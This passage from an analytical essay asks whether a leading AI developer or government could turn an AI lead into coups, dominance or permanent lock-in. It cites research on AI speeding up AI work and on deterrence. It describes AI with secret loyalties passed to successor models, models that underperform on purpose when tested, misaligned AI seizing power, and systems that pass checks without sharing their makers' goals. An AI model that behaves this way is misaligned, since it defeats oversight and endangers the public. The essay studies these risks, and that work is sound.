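c × g<sup>L</sup> > n

A leader with a three-month lead and twice the computing power of each of five rivals needs 39-fold growth a year to cross the threshold, instead of the 625-fold it would need with equal computing power. At sixfold growth, it needs about 3.2 times as much computing power as each rival, or 39% of the world's total. A modest lead in software therefore lets an actor cross the threshold with well under half of the world's chips.

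Success can help a project pay for those chips. In his review, Kokotajlo listed several reasons why a lead might help a project get further ahead. A project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment more easily, and more users can give it more data. Large companies also lobby for regulations that make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that rapidly rising development costs could concentrate AI in fewer hands. If some companies can no longer afford to compete, the leader has fewer rivals and needs less growth to exceed their combined capability.

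A government could have the same effect by bringing several companies under its control. If the leader has 1.6 times the labour of each of its five rivals, and its government merges it with two of them, the new actor has 3.6 times the labour of a single rival. The other three rivals together have only 3 times, so the new actor crosses the combined threshold on the day of the merger.

Withholding a model can extend the leader's advantage without improving its AI, because rivals can't distil the model and outsiders can't use its labour. Cotra considers a company that keeps its most advanced AI internal and sells it to nobody, including its own government. Forethought describes a narrower version in which chief executives or officials demand exclusive access within a project, on grounds of security or productivity. A group much smaller than the company or government that built the leading AI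 could then control it.

A company that withholds its best model from sale gives up revenue that could have paid for more computing power. A project with government funding or very patient investors could bear that loss more easily. Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario begins with several leading companies going quiet after governments nationalise them or investors give them huge sums.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

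Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that by August 2026 its AI, Claude, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how much of each kind of work AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

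A company's own AI is not an independent judge of that company's automation. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, because people might have done the same tasks almost as quickly.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, under every economic model he tried. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

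METR measured the pace of progress more directly in its own investigation. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

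The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on this index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If only Anthropic is accelerating, its lead is growing in time as well as in capability, but if all developers are accelerating, their lead times may stay the same or even shrink.

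METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding properly because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

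In the worked example, doubling the pace would not give the leader more labour than all its rivals combined. Sixfold growth a year would become 36-fold, and a three-month lead would then give the leader 2.4 times as much labour as each rival. That is more than two equal rivals have together, but less than five have. This is only an illustration, because labour does not necessarily grow twice as fast when a benchmark index rises twice as fast.

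The evidence looks weaker to anyone who can see only released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out that reading.

Anthropic was unsure how to describe its own pace. In a public document in August, it said that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's mid-July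 models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credited AI with some of his company's progress in an interview published on 29 November 2026, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This is a weaker claim than saying that AI does the research by itself. Faster releases also don't prove that capabilities are rising faster, since a company can release smaller improvements more often.

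METR also tracks AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had previously doubled every seven months and then roughly every four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At the latest rate, a developer three months ahead of its rivals has models that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long.

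A computer can check the answers to most of these tasks, so developers can train AI on them intensively. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to verify. AI research also requires a lot of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

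AI models also show signs of improving judgement. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is still a smaller decision than choosing which problem to work on, and researchers may wait months to learn whether they chose the right problem.

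A sharper acceleration might not be visible in advance. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing benchmarks cannot adequately forecast automated AI research and that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out beforehand. Almost all the empirical evidence comes from what companies choose to release, and a company with a growing lead would have commercial reasons to release less.

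## What could an actor so far ahead do to everyone else?

To override its rivals, a leader would have to turn its AI labour into power over them. Until now, gaining that kind of power has always required many people to cooperate.

### Why rulers have needed other people

The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, points out that a dictator cannot rule without police officers, censors, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats, any of whom may be lazy, corrupt or part of a plot. The most capable subordinates are the most dangerous, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to lead a coup. Dictators have therefore usually preferred loyal people to talented ones, and their governments make worse decisions as a result.

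Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier think AI could help autocrats watch their subordinates more closely, or replace them. For example, AI could flag a change in a local official's spending without relying on informants who have interests of their own.

Democracies rely on the same check. Forethought notes that mature democracies rarely experience military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter has to overcome both that loyalty and that expectation, which an army of obedient machines would not have.

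Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to whole societies. They think economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. For instance, a state that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would depend much less on its citizens' work. In their account, people lose influence slowly, without anyone plotting to take it and without any actor being far ahead. A large lead would make the lost influence more likely to go to one actor.

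### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

In a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that a small group, or even one person, could seize control of a state using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack. They identify three risk factors.

AI workers could be loyal to the head of an institution even if nobody is planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, an army replaces soldiers with AI-controlled robots during tensions with a rival. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, pushes for the robots to obey him. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't clearly specify what to do when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. A better rule is hard to write because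 the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, and many people would not trust a robot to refuse orders on its own judgement.

AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. In 2025, Forethought considered the known examples of deceptive AI basic and easy to discover. Adding a secret loyalty also took so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. But a chief executive whose researchers are all AI systems would not need human help to add one. Each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next, so the tampering might happen long before any army bought and tested the finished product.

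Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. They might also be able to hide those capabilities, since a model secretly loyal to them could deliberately do badly when outsiders tested it.

These risk factors can reinforce one another. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional scenario in which Nathan Reeves runs a single American AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him, then orders it to make every later system secretly loyal to him. Outside inspectors can't detect this loyalty because the project's AI is so far ahead of anything they have. The armed forces deploy the new systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

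### Which coups depend on a lead

The risk from exclusive access to powerful AI depends heavily on one actor being ahead. If many actors had equally good AI for hacking and weapons research, they could keep one another in check. But a president whose army runs on loyal, obedient robots could stage a coup even if ten companies sold equally good robots.

Secret loyalties fall in between. An executive doesn't need a lead to insert one, but a lead makes it harder to find. If Cedar's AI is nearly as good as Alder's, their government can hire Cedar to inspect Alder's systems. If Alder is far ahead, it will probably supply most of the army's AI and may be the only company with the expertise to inspect those systems.

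Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. The last column of the table shows how Forethought's reasoning applies to the size of the lead.

| Route | AI the armed forces must already use | Importance of a large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Giving orders to robots that obey one person | Fully autonomous systems in wide use | Low |
| Activating a secret loyalty | Fully autonomous systems in wide use | Moderate, mainly because it makes detection harder |
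| Hacking military AI | Fully autonomous systems in wide use | High |
| Secretly building a new force | None | High |

Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if only one project is at the frontier, but still serious if several companies have similar capabilities. A trigger that requires one actor to have more AI capability than all others combined would therefore miss some of the danger.

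### From one country to the rest of the world

A coup in the leading country could be the first step towards wider control. When they announced their report, the Forethought researchers wrote that the best way to rule the world might be to take over the United States, or whichever country led in superhuman AI, and expand from there. Hadshar has also described a scenario, discussed in her interview with 80,000 Hours, in which one company's AI pulls far ahead through an intelligence explosion and its executives come to dominate the United States and eventually the world.

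Military research is the most obvious use for a large supply of AI labour. Forethought calculates that if AI were as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a project could run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Even a small fraction of that would be far more labour than the whole world now puts into military research. The calculation depends on a large leap in efficiency, and it covers only the thinking, not the work of testing and building weapons.

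With much better AI, the leading actor might find flaws in many different military systems at once, then use cyberattacks to disable some and take control of the rest, including weapons that others had already built. This needs a wide gap in capability, because a defender with similar AI could find and fix many of the same flaws first.

Persuasion needs no military hardware. AI could help a politician plan a campaign, produce propaganda and find weak points in constitutional safeguards. But the economist Page (2026) suggests in *AI and democracy* that citizens could also have AI agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. How well that worked would depend on who controlled the agents, and if everyone's agents ran on Alder's AI, they would be a poor check on Alder.

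A leader could also become overwhelmingly rich. No company now earns as much as 1% of the world's income and no country earns more than a quarter, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. If a company with 0.5% doubled its income every year while everyone else's grew by 3%, it would have more than half of the total in about eight years. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes a developer that makes its AI widely available but captures almost all of the economic benefit. Its customers might gain a little from every purchase and still lose most of their bargaining power. This route is slow, however, and until the company has some other source of power, its wealth depends on courts and governments that recognise its property.

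### Relying on the leader for protection

Cotra's warning is mainly about defence. She compares AI to the cars police need to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix flaws because AI has become so good at finding them. Cotra expects the same to happen with fraud, propaganda and drone attacks, until every country's armed forces depend on AI to protect them from everyone else's AI.

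As long as several companies sell equally good protection against AI, a customer who distrusts one can switch to another. If one company is far ahead, its rivals' products may be useless against its AI, leaving the world to rely on that company for protection from its own AI. Cotra uses Claude as the example.

If such a company sells its best AI, the police and armed forces come to rely on a product that may be loyal to the company or its chief executive instead of the chain of command. Cotra likens this to a government run by foreign double agents. If the company keeps its best AI to itself, everyone else is vulnerable, and she thinks the company could quickly develop weapons that threaten even the American armed forces.

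The leader could gain much influence this way without attacking anyone. Suppose Alder, at 120 in the earlier table, sells Birch the software that protects its banks and power grid. If Alder threatens to stop updating the software, Birch's nuclear missiles are little help, because firing them would not secure the banks. Birch could refuse to buy from Alder in the first place, but then it would be more exposed to everyone else who has powerful AI.

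This argument holds only if weaker AI can't defend against stronger AI. Defenders have some advantages, such as knowing their own systems and being able to disconnect the most important ones. Nobody knows how large a gap in capability those advantages could offset. Others would also take time to become dependent on the leader. Government departments can take years to replace their software, so the leader would have to stay ahead long enough to become indispensable.

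### A leading system that nobody controls

In the cases so far, the leader's AI does what somebody wants. It might instead be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Forethought's researchers consider this danger very similar to an AI-enabled coup. In both cases, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power, for itself or for the small group that controls it.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, think misalignment is very likely. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably pursue the wrong goals, and they expect this to cause human extinction. They also warn that AI can pass human ability quickly. In the board game Go, AI took one year to progress from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to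 never losing one against the strongest. On their view, building a superintelligent system this way would be disastrous whoever did it and however close the builder's rivals were.

The lead matters more to people who are less certain of disaster. Developers could use a second system of similar ability to check the first for signs of deception, or to defend against it. If one system is far ahead of all others, only humans and weaker AI can do either.

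Several comparable systems might not be enough either. Cotra notes that developers are likely to train them in broadly similar ways, so they could share faults. If the AIs running the American and Chinese armed forces were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to remove both governments, even if their goals differed.

A misaligned AI might also help someone stage a coup and then take power from them. Gunitsky retells a Stanisław Lem story in which a robot king, fearing betrayal, kills his ministers and his family. He then has himself extended through the whole capital until nobody is left to betray him, but his own dreams plot against him when he falls asleep.

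The physicists Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki are more cautious. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they accept that money, computing power and freedom of action could help a system achieve many goals. But they say this doesn't mean that every capable AI must seek power or resist people who try to stop it, because that depends on the system and the constraints around it.

### Nuclear deterrence

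A nuclear power can answer an attack with enormous destruction, even if it is losing. Suppose Birch has five missile submarines at sea and Alder has a 90% chance of destroying each one in a surprise attack. If the five attempts are independent, Alder destroys all five only 59% of the time. If its chance against each submarine rises to 99%, it destroys all five 95% of the time.

Missile defences would have to be almost perfect as well. If one submarine survived with 60 warheads and the defences had a 95% chance of stopping each one, three would get through on average. The chance of stopping all 60 would be about 5%.

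AI could weaken deterrence if it produced a breakthrough that worked against every submarine or every warhead at once. The five attempts would then no longer be independent. A new tracking method, for example, could reveal every submarine on the same day.

In a Forethought podcast released on 10 November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed a possible route through space. SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and the planned Golden Dome system would place missile interceptors in orbit. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to break nuclear deterrence but refrain from using it. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the satellites, attacking them with ground-based lasers or striking the launch sites.

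Deterrence also works only against acts that a state would risk its own destruction to stop. Few governments would start a nuclear war because a foreign company had captured their software market or influenced an election. Nuclear weapons also can't stop a coup inside the country that owns them, and plotters who succeeded would control the weapons. So deterrence is a strong reason to doubt that the leading actor could suddenly conquer the world by force, but it protects much less against coups, persuasion and economic dependence.

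### Slow factories

AI may be able to design a weapon in days, but building factories, obtaining raw materials and running tests take longer. Suppose an actor has 10,000 military robots and wants 10 million, which requires about ten doublings. This would take about ten years if the number doubled every year, and about two and a half years even if it doubled every three months. A leader that is three months ahead would have to keep its lead for years, or find something faster than building an army.

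The same applies to the drones that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined filling an aircraft hangar, one for every person on Earth. They would be easy to store, but a factory making a million a day would need more than 20 years to produce them.

Production could speed up once robots do the work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour after manufacturers scale up. These robots would first have to match humans at physical work, which will take significant technical progress.

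A coup also needs far less hardware than a war. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Someone who hacks robots already in service needs even less. Slow hardware production is therefore a much better argument against rapid world conquest than against the seizure of one country, and whoever seized that country could gain its factories and weapons.

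### Governments and insiders

The leading AI company's offices and data centres are in a country whose government has police, courts and an army. That government could cut off the company's electricity or take the company over long before the company's AI could resist.

To do this in time, the government has to know what is happening. Forethought observed in 2025 that companies did not have to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. The government also has to be willing to act. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that executives of the largest AI companies and President Donald Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment on 29 September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. The government has so far chosen to supervise the companies lightly, but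 this doesn't mean it has lost the power to stop one.

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that might gain such a lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls it "deeply unclear" whether society's institutions are mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

A government that takes over the leading company also controls its AI. One reader of Cotra's essay replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. He expected the executive branch to gain a lot of control over the values of frontier AI and the release of new models, and thought this would create its own risk of concentrated power. The state's power over companies is a good reason to worry less about company executives, though it may also make heads of government more of a concern.

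People inside the project could also warn others or refuse to help. This is a serious obstacle for a plotter while humans do most of the research, but it weakens as AI replaces them. Each of the plotter's steps may look innocent at the time. An executive can cite security when restricting access to the best model and productivity when replacing a team. By the time the purpose becomes clear, few employees may be left to object.

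However, a ruler who replaces people with AI takes on new problems. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, disputing the common view that it makes repression cheap, fast and precise. A ruler with no human aides would also have nobody to ask whether the AI was still loyal.

### Putting numbers on the routes

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. "Nonplus" is Stefan Torges's username on the discussion forum LessWrong. Forethought had published the essay under Torges's own name in its newsletter on 16 November 2026.

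The 23% estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on researchers solving the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. A reader who doubts either assumption would need a lower figure for this danger. For example, someone who gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and gives researchers a 50% chance of solving alignment if it does, would multiply 23% by 0.8 and 0.5 to get about 9%. The 9% excludes takeovers by misaligned AI and any cases where a small group took control even though researchers had not fully solved alignment.

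Torges based the estimates on his overall intuitions and a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed intuitions. He describes the ranges as wide. There are no past AI takeovers to check the estimates against, so the 23% is one informed person's judgement.

The split between the routes may be more useful than the total. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. Torges considers the two largest routes to be an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company.

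Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. Torges keeps this figure low mainly because the company's government could notice the company's growing strength and intervene. If the government failed to notice, or depended on the company for its defence, as Cotra fears, the 8% would be too low. Forethought's earlier comparison of who might first build human-level AI also rated a company the least likely to end up ruling, but this isn't independent support, because Forethought published both.

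None of these routes is defined by whether the actor crosses the combined threshold. A head of government who teams up with a company might cross it by bringing several companies under one authority, as in the merger example, but might also take power with much less than half of the world's AI labour.

### Why concentration is not yet catastrophe

An actor that could do all this might instead use its position to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, and then share power again. In the Sienickis' account, permanent disempowerment takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence. People would first have to hand over important decisions to AI, then lose any real influence over them, and finally lose every realistic way to regain that influence. People who have delegated a decision may still be able to replace the AI system or take the decision back.

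Rule by very few people could waste much of the future's potential even if the rulers meant well. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers how many people should share power to bring about a future close to the best possible one. Having more powerholders creates more opportunities for trade between people with different values and plausibly improves their reflection, but it also makes conflict and coordination failures more likely. The essay's estimate of the best number is between 10,000 and 1 million, provided the powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. Torges's limit of 25 people is at least 400 times smaller. The estimate doesn't include other objections to concentrated power, including its unfairness to everyone who has no say.

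## Could its power become permanent?

A large lead in AI may be temporary, since rivals can catch up within months. If the leader uses those months to take over decisions once shared with others, it has concentrated power, but courts, elections, revolts or foreign pressure may still undo this. Lock-in is a further stage, in which the leader's rule, or the values behind it, becomes so entrenched that it lasts for a very long time.

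### From a lead to lock-in

A lead turns into concentrated power only if the leader gains something that will outlast the lead, such as an army or control of a government. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, a leading company or country could also do this less violently, by buying up rare minerals and the best sites for power stations before others see their value, filing patents on an unprecedented scale, or shaping regulation in its own favour. Industry in space could draw on far more energy, since Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Whoever built it first could come to dominate everyone else without attacking them or making them any poorer.

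Concentrated power leads to lock-in only if the leader also disables the means by which people could correct the situation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* names several, including accountability, institutional constraints and decisions that people can contest. A president who commands a robot army but still has to leave office after an election is still constrained by at least one of them. The leader and any successors must also want to stay in power.

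William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a ruler could make their rule permanent without having the means to do so at the start. A world government that is very likely to survive for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. A regime with a constant 1% risk each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. Suppose instead that the risk is 5% over the first 10 years, 5% over the next 20, 5% over the next 40, and so on. The regime then has a 60% chance of surviving ten such periods, or about 10,000 years, but will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk also halves each period, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about a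 90% chance of never falling.

Lock-in can happen even when escape remains possible. MacAskill uses a definition by the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in when people could not have predicted its long-run outcome beforehand, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A dictator who could resign at any time, but almost certainly never will, fits this definition.

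### Why past regimes ended

Svolik (2012) argues that dictators face threats from the people they rule and from the elites they rule with. The elites have been the greater danger. In his data on dictators in power between 1946 and 2008, about two thirds lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those.

AI officials and soldiers that never defected would remove most of this danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. AI surveillance and lie detection could also make popular revolts harder by identifying dissenters before they organise. Later regimes might not need to watch anyone. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes a dictatorship that designs the preferences of its AI workers, and eventually those of children, so that the whole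 population supports it.

Death has so far limited how long any ruler could hold power. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind onto a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

However, the political scientists Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in *When Dictators Die* that a dictator's death rarely brings down the regime. They studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that the regime survived through the following year in 87% of cases. According to Good Authority, coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a leader died in office, compared with 32% when autocrats left power in other ways.

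These figures suggest that a ruler's immortality would do little to protect a regime from sudden collapse. It could matter more over several decades, because successors can change a ruler's policies. The Soviet Union lasted 38 years after Stalin's death, but the next leaders soon ended his mass terror.

Values also drift without any struggle for power, as each generation adopts only some of its parents' beliefs and new technology upsets old arrangements. MacAskill expects advanced technology to weaken both causes. People might be able to edit their own minds, and a religious zealot could use this to become incapable of doubt. Disruptive inventions would become rare once society had discovered nearly everything it could. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot.

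Even when regimes fell, power often stayed concentrated. Geddes, Wright and Frantz note in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another. Rebels who captured a government run by obedient machines would inherit the machines and need fewer allies to stay in power than earlier rebels did.

### How AI could preserve a set of rules

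*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, explains how a regime could last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can. MacAskill's Forethought essay summarises the paper's argument with the example of a dominant world power that wants to make a constitution permanent.

The power first trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It then either lets this AGI run the government or builds every military and police system to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the rules are unclear. These systems also stop anyone from building armed AI that is loyal to something else.

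The power also stores copies of the AGI in several places. Suppose there are five copies, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the survivors replace any losses at the end of each year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in 10 billion. But as with Birch's submarines, the risks may not be independent, because one cyberattack could reach every copy.

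AGIs that keep learning could gradually drift from their original goals. To prevent this, the dominant actor would periodically reload the original AGI to check the newer ones. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

Storing the AGI unchanged is probably the easiest part of the scheme. The original would also have to apply its rules to situations its makers never imagined, and newer systems would have to accept its rulings. The scheme also depends on solving the alignment problem, because the copies would preserve even a slight error in the goal the makers gave the first AGI.

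Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". That treatment relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. Riedel's later paper with Finnveden and Shulman is much more thorough, but it is still an argument about technology that nobody has built.

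### Why outside rivals matter most

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), described a dilemma for totalitarian states. To last, they need successors who still believe in the system. But while freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must either expose those successors to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

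Bostrom lists other ways neighbours limit the damage a bad state can do. A state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors or be invaded. Some of its people can emigrate, foreign inventions can reach it, and reformers can follow the example of more successful societies. None of this would help people living under a bad "singleton", his term for a world order with a single highest authority.

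A foreign rival can therefore undermine a regime by inventing better technology, even if the regime's loyal machines might prevent coups and revolts for centuries.

The combined threshold matters for lock-in mainly because an actor that passes it may be able to stop its rivals from growing. If Alder has 120 units of AI labour and its three rivals have 100 between them, the rivals can still offer refuge, set an example and keep improving their own AI. If all four actors double their labour every year, Alder stays at 55% of the total. But if Alder can stop the others from growing while it doubles three times, it will have 960 units to their 100, or 91% of the total. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes stopping rivals as the step that makes dominance permanent, with the first actor to gain a decisive advantage using it to shut down all other AI programmes by force.

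An actor just over the combined threshold might be unable to do this, for the same reasons that a fight is hard to predict. But it would be in a much better position to try than an actor whose rivals together had more capability than it did.

Lock-in is also possible without one dominant power. If defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way, each country could keep its territory and political system indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this could happen after people settle other star systems, which might be very hard to conquer. The settlers' initial division of those star systems could then last, even if each settler had started with only a small share of the world's AI labour.

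### Is lock-in as bad as extinction?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, alongside human extinction. It defines such a risk as any threat that would permanently prevent humanity from reaching its full potential. In either case, people could not learn from the failure and do better next time.

Permanent power could also end moral progress. Abolishing slavery and winning votes for women both required people to change existing power structures, which a regime with perfect surveillance and automated enforcement might have prevented. AI systems have already learned racist and sexist views, as the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has noted. Had people trained such systems in the 1960s, the moral defects would have been worse, and many people at the time would have seen nothing wrong. Today's values may contain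 similar mistakes, so even a well-meaning ruler could make a terrible wrong permanent.

How bad lock-in would be compared with extinction depends on how good the future would otherwise have been. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the best possible future is worth 100, and the future without lock-in would be worth 30 on average. Extinction would then lose 30 points, and a locked-in regime worth 10 would lose 20. A regime worth 25 would lose only 5, while one with enough suffering to fall below 0 would be worse than extinction.

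It also depends on how much weight we give distant generations. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will usually consider extinction far worse than dictatorship, because extinction kills all of them, while most could survive under a dictatorship. If people who live thousands or millions of years from now count equally, how long the regime lasts matters much more.

MacAskill thinks extinction is less special than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if all life on Earth ended, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe at around 50%. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives here, and the value of preventing it would depend on whether humans would do better than their replacements. A misaligned AI that took over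 would probably build a civilisation too. He argues that people who believe they can tell such a future would be worse have little reason to refuse to compare futures under different human rulers.

Much of the argument depends on those estimates about other species and aliens, which are guesses. A reader who thinks replacement is unlikely will still see extinction as a special case, but might also worry about lock-in, since a bad regime could waste most of the same future.

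MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument also doesn't require power to be strictly permanent. They would count a stable global dictatorship as a grave problem even if a very small chance of revolution remained, because most of the future's expected value would still be lost.

### Would anyone choose it, and would it hold?

A ruler who could make a regime permanent might choose not to. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might later give up power or think hard about which values to promote. But he notes that rulers have often tried to entrench themselves, and that someone who has held power for ten years has much the same reasons to keep it for another ten. Power helps rulers protect whatever they value. Longer lives would make entrenchment more tempting, because rulers could enjoy the benefits of a lasting regime themselves.

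MacAskill's historical examples are better evidence that rulers want to entrench their views than that they succeed. The crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. But in England, Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later.

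He also expects matters to be made worse by the kind of person who gains such power, because people who fight their way to the top of the world are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictator also never has to listen to opposing arguments.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that values would stay fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values. Software can also last indefinitely, but it constantly changes and decays. He sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI's values would sit in a separate part of the system, unaffected by everything else it learns. He also argues that immortality alone would not bring anyone to power, since many immortal beings could go on competing.

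Reloading the original AGI partly answers Hanson, because firms and nations cannot restore their founders. Whether it is enough depends on how well an old system could judge much more advanced ones, which might learn to pass its checks without sharing its goals.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) offers a related argument that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. These states depend on loyalty to a party, nation or cause, which an AI agent can only simulate. On this view, autonomous agents may break the law or work against the government, while growing numbers of citizens lose their jobs and turn against it. This objection is strong as long as AI remains hard to align. It is less reassuring about concentrated power in general, because an AI that escaped its ruler's control might seize power for itself.

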